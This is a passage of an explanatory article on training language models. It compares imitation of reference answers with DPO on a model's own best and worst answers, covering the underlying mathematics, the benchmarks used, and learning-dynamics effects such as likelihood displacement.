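# Learning from a model's own best and worst answers, compared with imitating reference answers

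## What is being compared, and on which tests?

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of writing. This makes it fluent but not very useful, so they train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. They can train it to copy answers written by a person or a stronger model. Or they can have it write several answers to each question, rank those answers, and train it to favour its best over its worst.

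Both approaches work, and developers commonly use one after the other, but it is much less clear which teaches the model more. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, point out that published results conflict. In some, training on the model's own fresh answers appears essential, while in others plain imitation does well enough. This is partly because the two procedures differ in several respects at once, so a single head-to-head experiment cannot show which difference mattered.

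### Answers as probabilities

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Choosing one token after another builds up an answer y, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The model defines a probability distribution over all the answers it might give, so if it is asked the same question five times, it will usually produce five different answers. A setting called temperature controls how far this sampling strays from the most likely tokens. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to shift the distribution, and the methods compared here differ in which answers they make more or less likely.

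The most direct way is to pick an answer and make it more probable. This is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, which amounts to imitation. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, write its objective as the sum of log π(y | x) over all the prompts and answers in the training set, which training makes as large as possible. With a minus sign in front it becomes a loss to make small, and because the log of a product is a sum of logs, it splits up token by token:

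SFT loss = −Σ log π(y | x) = −Σ Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.36 and the loss is 1.02. If training raises the first token's probability to 0.7, the answer's probability rises to about 0.50 and the loss falls to 0.69. The formula doesn't measure the quality of y, so training treats mediocre and excellent answers the same way. Quality is controlled only when someone chooses the answers for the training set. These are usually reference responses, which are curated answers from people or a stronger model.

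SFT came first, and for a while the standard next step was reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes that pipeline. Developers fine-tuned a model on good answers, sampled pairs of answers from it, and asked people which answer in each pair was better. They used those choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores without letting it drift too far from where it started. This worked, but it was complicated and often unstable. The paper showed that developers could skip the reinforcement learning and train on the pairs directly, using an ordinary classification loss that raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one. This method is called direct preference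 optimisation, or DPO. Many variants followed. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, examined more than ten of them and complained that each was reported to beat DPO in experiments that differed in model, data and metric. The whole family is called preference optimisation.

### The best-worst recipe

DPO trains on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The original paper describes sampling both answers from the model about to be trained, but it also notes that in practice people would want to reuse public datasets, whose answers often come from other models. The best-worst recipe uses the model's own answers and automates the labelling.

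Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, give a current version, with settings they took over from SimPO, one of the DPO variants:

1. For each of 60,000 instructions, sample five answers from the model at a temperature of 0.8.
2. Have a judge score them. A judge can be a person, a reward model, or a language model with a prompt that asks it to compare answers. If the judge works by comparison, it compares every answer with every other, ten comparisons in all, and each answer's average result becomes its score.
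3. Keep the top answer and the bottom answer, and discard the three in between.
4. Train on that pair with DPO.

Suppose the prompt is "How do I get candle wax out of a wool rug?" and the model produces the answers below. The answers and scores are invented.

| | Answer, in short | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Harden the wax with ice, scrape it off, then lift the rest with a cool iron over paper | 8.5 |
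| B | Iron it through paper | 7 |
| C | The same advice as A, after three paragraphs on the history of candles | 6 |
| D | Call a professional cleaner | 4 |
| E | Pour boiling water on it and scrub hard | 1.5 |

The best-worst pair is A over E, so training raises the probability of A relative to E and does not use B, C or D. But the scores only rank these five answers against each other. If the model had learned nothing about wool, all five might have been bad, and the recipe would still have favoured the least bad one.

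Researchers differ in how many answers they sample per prompt and when they sample them. Khaki and colleagues sampled sixteen answers per prompt and scored them with a reward model of 6.9 billion parameters. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, sampled eight. Researchers call data "on-policy" when it consists of answers from the current or a very recent version of the model being trained. Shi and colleagues sample everything once, before DPO begins, so the data becomes slightly less on-policy as the model changes. Yang and colleagues sample new answers during training.

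### Five ways to train, and three differences between them

Researchers have tried at least five training methods relevant to this comparison, including imitating reference answers and learning from rankings of the model's own answers.

| Training | Answer to favour | Answer to disfavour | Needs a judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on reference responses | Reference response | None | No |
| SFT on the model's own best answer | Model's own | None | Yes |
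| Preference optimisation on the model's own best and worst | Model's own | Model's own | Yes |
| Preference optimisation on other models' pairs | Another model's | Another model's | Yes |
| Preference optimisation on mixed pairs | Reference response | Model's own | No |

In the rug example, imitation of reference responses means getting a sixth answer from a stronger model and training on that alone. SFT on the model's own best answer, known as rejection-sampling fine-tuning, means training on A and ignoring E. A mixed pair consists of the stronger model's answer and one of the five. The stronger model's answer is assumed to be better, so nobody has to score the answers.

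SFT on reference responses and best-worst training differ in three ways. In best-worst training, the model writes the answers itself, the training data includes bad answers as well as good ones, and a judge selects both, using whatever it learned about answer quality in its own training. If best-worst training comes out ahead, any of these differences could be the reason. The model may learn more easily from text it was already likely to write, it may have needed examples of what to avoid, or it may have learned from a very good judge's choice of pairs. A win for the reference responses is just as ambiguous, since it may only mean that a much stronger model wrote them.

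Shi and colleagues compared SFT on answers from DeepSeek-V3, a frontier model, with DPO on pairs of the smaller model's own answers, ranked by a reward model called ArmoRM. The result therefore depends on how well DeepSeek-V3 writes and how well ArmoRM judges, as well as on the two training methods. They also showed the judge the reference responses to help it rank the model's own answers, a setup the grid doesn't include. A reference can therefore affect training through the ranking, even when the model isn't trained to imitate it.

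Cleaner comparisons change one thing. With the same samples and the same judge, best-worst training differs from SFT on the model's own best answer only by adding the bad answer and the change of loss that it requires. Moving from SFT on reference responses to mixed pairs also adds a bad answer and keeps the good one the same. Comparing DPO on other models' pairs with DPO on the model's own pairs isolates the effect of authorship, provided the judging stays comparable. To keep it comparable, Khaki and colleagues, whose ready-made pairs came from WebGPT, a dataset of answers to questions that people had compared, trained the reward model for one set of runs on WebGPT comparisons alone. The reward model that ranked the new answers was therefore trained on no preference labels beyond those in the old pairs. Yang and colleagues did much the same with UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4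 labelled answers from other models.

Tajwar and colleagues similarly sort training methods. Two of their axes are whether a method samples new answers from the model during training, and whether it has a "negative gradient", which lowers the probability of some answers. SFT on preferred answers from a fixed dataset has neither property, and reinforcement learning has both. Repeated rounds of SFT on the model's own best answers have only the sampling, while DPO on a fixed dataset has only the negative gradient. The best-worst recipe falls between DPO on a fixed dataset and full reinforcement learning, depending on how often the developer resamples. Their scheme has no axis for the judge, which is an important omission here because a judge is often the most expensive and most knowledgeable component.

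### What "more training signal" could mean

People who favour one method often say it gives the model more signal. This can mean at least four things, and which method gives more signal depends on the meaning used.

A reference answer carries far more information per prompt than a best-worst ranking. A 300-token reference answer would carry 300 bits if the model gave each token a probability of one half. In a best-worst pair, the model wrote both answers, so only the ranking comes from outside. Picking the best and worst of five answers has twenty possible outcomes, so the ranking carries at most about 4.3 bits. But most of the 300 bits in the reference answer settle wording, such as whether to say "brown paper" or "kitchen paper", which has little to do with whether the advice is sound. The few bits in the ranking are all about quality, at least if the judge is good.

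The amount of training signal per label is harder to measure, because the number of labels depends on how the judge works. Shi and colleagues used ten comparisons to produce each training pair, or 600,000 judgments for 60,000 prompts. Khaki and colleagues scored each of sixteen answers separately, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt. Their method kept every pair whose scores were far enough apart, rather than only the best and worst answers. At the loosest setting they tried on one dataset, this produced 63,938 pairs from 10,300 prompts, with no more scoring than the best-worst method would require.

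Which method is cheaper depends on who writes the reference answers and who judges the sampled ones, so a claim about cost is hard to assess without knowing both. Rafailov and colleagues noted in 2023 that it is often easier to collect people's judgments about which answer is better than to collect expert demonstrations. That is a good reason to prefer ranking when people write the references, but a weaker one when a model writes them. Shi and colleagues paid DeepSeek about $40 for all 60,000 of their reference responses. Ranking required 300,000 sampled answers and 600,000 judgments, and they kept the cost down by using the model itself as the judge. The documentation of AlpacaEval, a widely used test that compares answers, lists prices per thousand comparisons of $300 for crowd workers, $13.60 for GPT-4 and $0.40 for the open model Llama 3 70B. At those rates, 600,000 judgments would cost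 $180,000, about $8,200 and $240 respectively.

The methods can also be compared on the quality of the finished model, which nearly all the experiments report. A method could be wasteful in every other respect and still produce the better assistant. Researchers have mostly measured this quality with one of a few automatic tests.

### The tests

AlpacaEval consists of 805 single-turn instructions, chosen to resemble what users typed into the public demo of an early chat model called Alpaca. The tested model and a baseline model both answer each instruction, and a language model judges the two answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) defines the win rate as the judge's probability that the tested model's answer is better, averaged over all 805 instructions. A model that matched the baseline would score 50%. Many papers also report a length-controlled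 win rate, which uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

AlpacaEval has two versions, and their scores are not comparable. Version 1 uses an old OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, as its baseline. Version 2 uses the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo and a different judge. GPT-4 scores 95.3% on version 1 and 23.6% on version 2, before any adjustment for length. The 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model drops from 26.5% to 2.6%. A score of 70% from Khaki and colleagues, who used the old baseline and only 300 of the questions, therefore isn't equivalent to 70% from Shi and colleagues.

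Even results labelled "AlpacaEval 2" may not come from the same test. Yang and colleagues use that name for a set-up with GPT-4o as both baseline and judge. Scores also differ slightly between papers that appear to follow the standard version. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a common starting model, has a length-controlled win rate of 22.9% in the paper by Zhao and colleagues and 25.0% in the one by Shi and colleagues, before any training by either group. A two-point gap between methods in different papers is therefore not evidence that one method is better. Scores from the same paper, with the same judge and baseline throughout, are much safer to compare.

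MT-Bench is a smaller test, introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics, coding and roleplay, and each question has a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each of the 160 replies from 1 to 10, and the model's score is the average. In the original paper, GPT-4 got 8.99, GPT-3.5 got 7.94, and LLaMA-13B, which was not trained as an assistant, got 2.61. The differences between training methods are far smaller, often a few tenths of a point.

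The third test, Arena-Hard, comes from *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024). A judge compares a model's answers with a strong baseline's on 500 difficult prompts. Users had submitted these prompts to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models.

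## How does each kind of training change the model?

SFT makes a single answer more likely, while DPO compares two answers. DPO's loss also uses a frozen copy of the model from before DPO training, an element carried over from the reinforcement learning that DPO replaced.

### From a reward to the DPO loss

Suppose a reward r(x, y) measures how good answer y is for prompt x. In practice the reward comes from a reward model, which is accurate only on text resembling what it learned from. If training pushes a language model too far towards high rewards, the model drifts into text where the scores mean little. The standard goal, which Rafailov and colleagues take as their starting point, therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the frozen copy π₀:

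maximise: average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Both terms are averages over the model π's own answers. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The number β sets how strongly π is penalized for moving away from π₀.

The model that maximises this goal has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) ÷ Z(x)

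The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, a prompt might have only four possible answers, A, B, C and D, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 under the frozen copy and rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The best model then gives A a probability of 0.17 if β is 1 and 0.96 if β is 0.1.

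For a real model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. Rafailov and colleagues remove it by turning the formula around, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

They combine this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of comparisons. It puts the probability that the chosen answer y_w beats the rejected answer y_l at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ). Only the difference between the rewards matters, and both answers share a prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. The loss is then the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to the observed preference:

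DPO loss = −log σ(m), where m = β log [π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)]

The margin m measures how much training has raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It starts at zero for every pair because the model and its frozen copy are identical before training.

Each training step moves the model's parameters in this direction:

β × σ(−m) × [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

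Here ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that raises the log-probability of y fastest. The term for the chosen answer is an ordinary SFT step. The term with the minus sign lowers the log-probability of the rejected answer, and Tajwar and colleagues call this the "negative gradient".

The factor σ(−m) weights each pair. It starts at 0.5, rises towards 1 if the model moves the wrong way on the pair, and shrinks towards 0 as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. It shrinks slowly. With β at 0.1, the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have to grow about 22,000-fold before the weight falls to 0.27, though for a 300-token answer this takes a rise of only about 3% in each token's probability. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without the weight.

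The loss does not include the judge's scores, so a pair scored 8.5 against 1.5 starts with the same weight as a pair scored 8.5 against 8.4. A developer can filter pairs by score gap beforehand, as in RS-DPO (Khaki et al.).

The derivation also assumes something that best-worst data violates. Under Bradley–Terry, A's reward of 1 against D's reward of 0 means that A wins 73% of comparisons. A judge that always marks the higher-scored answer as chosen makes A win every time. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out what DPO aims at without the Bradley–Terry assumption. If chosen answers come from a distribution π_w and rejected answers independently from π_l, the loss is lowest when

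π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β)

If β is 0.1 and an answer is twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, its probability is multiplied by about 1,000 before rescaling. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* that DPO's target differs from the one in the original paper. But developers usually stop training well before the model reaches any such target, so how the model changes along the way matters at least as much.

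### One training step on four answers

For the four-answer prompt, the model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, one per answer in this toy case. An SFT step on A adds 0.9 to A's logit, which is one minus A's probability, and lowers every other logit by that answer's own probability. A DPO step on the pair A over D adds 1 to A's logit, subtracts 1 from D's, and leaves B's and C's unchanged. To make the two steps comparable, the calculation omits DPO's factor of β × σ(−m).

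| Answer | Reward | Before | After SFT on A | After A over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| D | 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Expected reward | | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

A gains about the same amount of probability either way, but the gain comes from different answers. SFT lowers B, a decent answer, by 0.10 and D, the worst, by only 0.05, because its training example contains only A and gives no information about how B and D compare. Training on the pair, which labels D as bad, lowers D by 0.19.

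However, part of the pair's lead comes from taking a longer step. The pair moves the logits by a distance of 1.41, while SFT moves them by 1.05. Shortening the pair's step to 1.05 lowers its expected reward to 0.54, which removes about two thirds of the lead. Repeated SFT on A would also eventually bring the expected reward close to 1. The example therefore gives a reason to expect faster progress from pairs, but it doesn't imply that imitation gets stuck.

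### An answer the model almost never writes

The example can also include a fifth answer, R, a reference response that is better than A and comes from a stronger model. The model being trained gives R a probability of 0.001. One SFT step on R raises this to 0.0036, and six steps raise it to about 0.52.

Best-worst training can't do this until R turns up in a sample, because the judge can only choose among sampled answers. A set of five samples contains R about once in 200 tries, and a set of sixteen about once in 63. Until then, training on A over D leaves R's probability at roughly 0.001. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO has no gradient that raises the probability of a good answer missing from the comparisons. Even 0.001 is high for a real reference response. If a model gives each of 300 tokens a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of around 10⁻⁹⁰.

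Whether sampling can replace a reference answer depends on how often the model writes an equally good one, which varies with the prompt and the model. Such an answer doesn't have to match the reference word for word, so there may be a great many.

Best-worst labels also carry much less information than reference responses. Naming the best and worst of N answers carries at most log₂(N(N − 1)) bits, which grows slowly, from 4.3 bits for five answers to 7.9 for sixteen. Even a complete ranking of five answers carries only 6.9 bits. With five answers per prompt, the labels for 60,000 prompts would fit in about 32 kilobytes, while 60,000 reference responses of 300 tokens would take around 2.3 megabytes, assuming one bit per token.

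The case for training on pairs of the model's own best and worst answers has to be that the labels are useful, because they concern quality and apply to answers the model actually gives, including a bad one it gives often. But if the reference answer contains a fact or an approach that the model almost never comes up with, ranking the model's own answers won't supply it.

### The experiments behind the "negative gradient"

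Tajwar and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning on increasingly realistic problems. They examined separately whether it helps to sample new answers and whether it helps to make some answers less likely.

The first experiment used a bandit problem, a toy task in which a model picks an answer and receives a reward. The prompt was a single token and the answer was ten tokens long, with 100 possible tokens at each position. The reward was known exactly, so no judge could introduce errors. In one version, the starting model rarely picked the best tokens. In another, the best tokens were roughly the ones it already tended to pick.

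In an experiment on sampling, a model was repeatedly trained on the best of N of its own answers, a method called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. With the same total number of samples, the model learned faster and ended up better with small, frequent batches than with large ones that went stale as the model changed. Staleness did much less harm when the model already favoured good tokens.

To study the effect of lowering the probability of bad answers, they trained on a fixed set of answers. IPO, a close relative of DPO, beat imitation of the best answers. They then added a term to the imitation loss that lowered the probability of dispreferred answers, and imitation performed as well as IPO. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the bad answers contribute something, because the rest of the imitation loss stayed the same. IPO's advantage shrank when good tokens were already likely,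 and in a simpler one-token version of that case, imitating the best answers beat IPO.

The next experiments used language models with an artificial reward based on length. When the reward favoured very short answers, which the starting model seldom wrote, DPO did much better than SFT on the preferred answers. DPO also did better when the researchers skewed the preference data by cutting 95% of the answers to random, mostly short lengths. When the reward favoured answers close to the dataset's average answer length, which the model already wrote, the two methods performed about equally.

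The full-scale experiments used more ordinary preference data. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote two answers to each prompt from AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions, and a reward model used in place of human judges picked the better one. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback pairs that included answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In both cases DPO raised the average reward more than SFT on the preferred answers did.

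Finally, Tajwar and colleagues combined the two ingredients in a method close to best-worst training. They sampled several answers from the current model, ranked them with a reward model, and trained the model to prefer higher-ranked answers to lower-ranked ones. On the short-answer tasks, this beat DPO on fixed data, reinforcement learning, and repeated SFT on the model's own samples. On the average-length task, all the methods tied again. The reward model was trained on the same preference data as the offline methods, so the gain from fresh samples didn't depend on extra human labels.

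They concluded that fresh samples and a negative gradient help most when the model rarely gives the best answers. If good answers are already likely, offline SFT can be enough. The short answers in these experiments were only moderately rare, so the model could reach them in stages, by sampling slightly shorter answers, favouring those, and sampling again. In the five-answer example, the reference response R is rare and has no such path, so sampling misses it. A real task may or may not offer one.

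The evidence about imitation is limited. In the AlpacaFarm runs, SFT copied the better of two answers from the small model itself, so those runs provide little evidence about copying a much stronger model. The UltraFeedback runs come closer to testing that. At full scale, the outcome measure was a reward model's score, and Tajwar and colleagues didn't study how the reward model's quality affects the comparison.

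### Mode-seeking and mode-covering

Tajwar and colleagues explain these results through two ways of matching a model π to a target distribution q. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions.

Forward KL, KL(q ‖ π), averages log(q/π) over answers from the target q. It becomes very large if the target often gives an answer that the model π almost never gives. Reducing it makes the model spread its probability over all the answers the target gives, which researchers call mode-covering (a mode is a peak of a distribution). Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ q), averages log(π/q) over the model's own answers. It penalises the model for giving answers that the target rarely gives, but hardly penalises it for leaving out some of the answers the target does give. The model can therefore concentrate on one peak, which is called mode-seeking.

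Tajwar and colleagues also give the size of a single training step for each. In a toy model with one logit per answer and a step size of η, the change in log π(y) is

- forward KL: η × [q(y) − π(y)] + a constant
- reverse KL: η × π(y) × [log(q(y) / π(y)) + KL(π ‖ q)] + a constant

The reverse-KL step contains a factor of π(y), so it is tiny for rare answers. Suppose the target gives R a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest among A to D in their old proportions. With η = 1 and constants omitted, forward KL pushes R up by 0.499 and reverse KL by 0.007. Reverse KL can be faster at shifting probability between answers the model already gives. For example, if the target puts about 0.8 on A, 0.1 on each of B and C, and almost nothing on D, one step widens the log-probability gap between A and D by 1.0 under forward KL and by 1.5 under reverse KL.

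SFT on fixed answers is a forward-KL method. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising the expected forward KL, and that maximising reward with a KL penalty is a reverse-KL problem. Tajwar and colleagues also classify reinforcement learning as a reverse-KL method, along with repeated SFT on the model's own samples.

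DPO fits this division less neatly. Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that offline contrastive methods don't minimise reverse KL, but still call these methods mode-seeking because the probability taken from rejected answers goes disproportionately to whatever was already most likely under the model. Their lemma about the negative gradient is fairly weak, since it only shows that for any model there is some set of pairs on which pushing down the rejected answers widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers at least as fast as training without that push. The lemma shows that the chosen answer itself gains probability only under the further condition that raising it doesn't tend to raise the rejected one, and very similar answers can break that condition.

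Theory gives another reason to distinguish DPO from reverse KL. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) derives a better error bound for a reverse-KL method than for one that trains the model on sampled pairs, even when both use the same reward model. The pair-based method depends more on how well the sampled answers cover the good ones.

Recent experiments mostly support the distinction between the two kinds of KL, although none compares SFT with DPO directly. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) swapped reverse for forward KL in a penalty that limits the size of each reinforcement-learning update. Training became steadier, but final performance was lower, which the paper attributes to reduced exploration.

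Work on distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher, uses both kinds of training. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds the same dependence on the student's own probability in the reverse-KL gradient, so it applies forward KL to the tokens the teacher supports. *UOPD* (2026), a method for training agents over many turns, applies reverse KL to the student actions it keeps and SFT to the teacher's corrections. This fits the example with R, which suggests using sampling to refine what a model already does and imitation to introduce what it rarely does.

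Pan and colleagues are more sceptical about how much the rejected answer contributes. They analysed a version of DPO in which the chosen answers are fixed and high-quality, and the rejected answers are fresh samples from the current model. They prove that when β is small, the gradient is close to that of SFT on the chosen answers plus a penalty for diverging from the frozen copy.

The four-answer example shows why. If A is always chosen and the rejected answer is a random sample, the rejected answer is A 10% of the time, B 40%, C 20% and D 30%. On average, the logits of A, B, C and D move by +0.9, −0.4, −0.2 and −0.3, which is exactly the SFT step on A.

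The comparison also included a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2. With chosen answers from Open Assistant 2, a public dataset, SFT raised the rate to 18.7% and DPO raised it to 19.0%. With UltraFeedback prompts, the rates were 35.8% for SFT and 37.6% for DPO. DPO was slightly ahead both times, but most of the gain came from the chosen answers.

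This result is strong evidence against the idea that any negative example is useful, but it doesn't cover best-worst pairs. In those pairs, a judge picks the worst of several samples as the rejected answer, so the downward pushes fall mainly on bad answers such as D and no longer average out to plain SFT. On this account, the rejected answer is useful because the judge selected it.

### When the chosen answer loses probability

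In the four-answer example, training on one answer changes the probabilities of the others only because the probabilities must add up to one. A real network uses the same parameters for all answers, so training on one answer also shifts the probabilities of others, sometimes in unwanted directions.

Imitating one answer also changes the probability of others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked the probabilities of many kinds of answer while training Pythia and Qwen models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. At first, SFT on a preferred answer also raised the probability of its paraphrases, the dispreferred answer to the same prompt, and even unrelated English sentences. These gains later reversed, but preferred answers to other training questions kept becoming more likely, which may help explain why a fine-tuned model sometimes answers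 one question with material that belongs to another. Tajwar and colleagues also found that SFT on preferred answers raised the probability of dispreferred ones. Imitating a good answer can therefore make a similar bad answer more likely, whereas DPO explicitly lowers the bad answer's probability.

DPO can make both answers less likely, because its loss depends only on the gap between their log-probabilities. If the chosen answer's log-probability drops from −100 to −110 and the rejected answer's drops from −105 to −130, the gap grows from 5 to 20 and the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement". It is common, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports sharp drops for both chosen and rejected answers on test data after DPO. Tajwar and colleagues saw both fall in their AlpacaFarm runs, but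 in their UltraFeedback runs the chosen answers became more likely, perhaps because answers from models of different ability were easier to tell apart.

The missing probability goes to other answers. This does little harm if those answers are also good, but Razin and colleagues found cases where it went to answers with the opposite meaning. They trained models on a single prompt that asked for agreement or disagreement in one token. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. Earlier papers had attributed such drops to limited model capacity or conflicts between training examples, but this one occurred with one example and one-token answers.

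The proposed explanation is geometric. A model represents each token as a vector and scores it by how well that vector lines up with the model's current internal state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves that state along the difference between their vectors, so whatever the two words share, including most of their negative meaning, cancels out.

A made-up example in two dimensions shows the effect. Let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (3, 0) and "Yes" (−2, 1), where the first number represents negativity. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1), which points away from negativity. Moving the state one step in that direction changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −1, −3 and +3. If their probabilities start at 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, half a step lowers "No" to 0.53 and raises "Yes" to 0.46. The DPO loss still falls, because the odds of "No" against "Never" rise from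 17 to 1 to about 46 to 1.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with CHES, a score computed from the model's internal states. They trained three models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The more similar the two answers in a pair were, the more the probability of the chosen answers fell, and with the least similar pairs it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict the effect.

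Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as better, and trained the models with DPO. The share of prompts refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. In more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so training was lowering the probability of one refusal in favour of another. The models had written these answers themselves, so on-policy data does not prevent displacement. Picking the best and worst of five answers would pair a refusal with a compliant answer more often than sampling two does, but a model that nearly always refuses would still produce many pairs of refusals.

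Ren and Sutherland identify a different cause, which they call the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of one answer, most of the freed probability goes to the answer that was already most likely. In the four-answer example, a step that only pushes D down leaves A at 0.10 and raises B from 0.40 to 0.54. Pushing down an answer the model almost never writes is especially wasteful. If the step pushes down the very rare R instead, it frees almost no probability, yet B still rises to 0.44 while A falls to 0.08 and C to 0.18.

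In the toy pair step, the upward push on A cancels this effect on the remaining answers. In real text it can't fully cancel it, because after two answers diverge, their later tokens have different contexts, and the rejected answer's tokens are pushed down with no upward push in the same context. In one of Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, nearly every answer they tracked became less likely, but the log-probability of the text formed from the model's top choice at each position rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. This may be why some models start to repeat themselves after long DPO training.

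The mode-seeking that Tajwar and colleagues describe and the squeezing that Ren and Sutherland describe have the same source. Probability moves to the output that is already most likely under the model, which helps if that output is good and does damage if it isn't.

The two causes of displacement have opposite implications for best-worst pairs. The model assigns its own answers reasonably high probability, so squeezing should be milder than with text from elsewhere. Ren and Sutherland give this as one reason on-policy DPO tends to do better. But samples from one model may also be more alike than answers from different models, which is the condition Razin and colleagues warn about. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, attributes squeezing to easy rejected answers, because DPO's weight often doesn't shrink the downward push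 on them enough. It doesn't consider squeezing inherent in preference optimisation.

### Remedies and their costs

A common remedy is to add an SFT term on the chosen answer to the DPO loss, to directly reward keeping that answer likely. In the refusal experiment, this stopped the refusal rate from falling. But like SFT alone, the added term tends to take probability from decent alternatives as well as bad ones.

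Keeping the chosen answer's probability high may also be the wrong aim for some tasks. In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that displacement is often a useful form of smoothing. Following instructions well involves many styles and several goals at once, so a better model may need to spread its probability beyond the answers in the dataset. They built a variant of DPO that raises the chosen answer's probability while lowering the rejected answer's or holding it steady, and trained Mistral-7B on two datasets.

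On one dataset the variant scored 24.0% on Arena-Hard, against 25.4% to 30.0% for ordinary DPO at four settings of β. On the other it scored 19.6%, within DPO's range of 18.5% to 23.4%. It beat DPO on a group of question-answering tests that depend on factual knowledge. Won and colleagues may be right that the two abilities call for different changes to the distribution, but the Arena-Hard differences are modest, and their theory depends on entropy estimates that they describe as unstable in at least one case.

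Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on both the chosen and rejected answers before DPO. The rejected answers are then no longer unlikely when DPO starts to push them down, so the squeezing is weaker. They compared this with SFT on the chosen answers alone, used identical DPO training in both cases, and had ChatGPT and Claude 3 judge the results.

| Passes of DPO | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge | Win rate, Claude 3 as judge |
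|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The first row shows that imitating bad answers makes the model slightly worse, and the benefit appears only after DPO. The judges disagree about how large the benefit is, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. This remedy is less necessary for best-worst pairs, because the model already gives their rejected answers a reasonable probability.

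Another option is to intervene on individual tokens. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis of squeezing to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples new answers at every iteration. The thesis also defines a score for spotting harmful tokens before an update.

Razin and colleagues raised refusal rates more by keeping only the 5% of refusal pairs with the least similar answers, after adjusting the similarity score for length, than by adding an SFT term. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. This filtering is simple, but it discards most of the answers that the developer has paid to sample and judge. Pairs from a varied set of models, labeled by people, also avoided the problem.

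## Does adding the worst answer help, compared with imitating the best one alone?

Researchers can measure what the worst answer adds by comparing best-worst training with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which uses the same samples and judge but imitates only the best answer.

### What imitating the best sample can do

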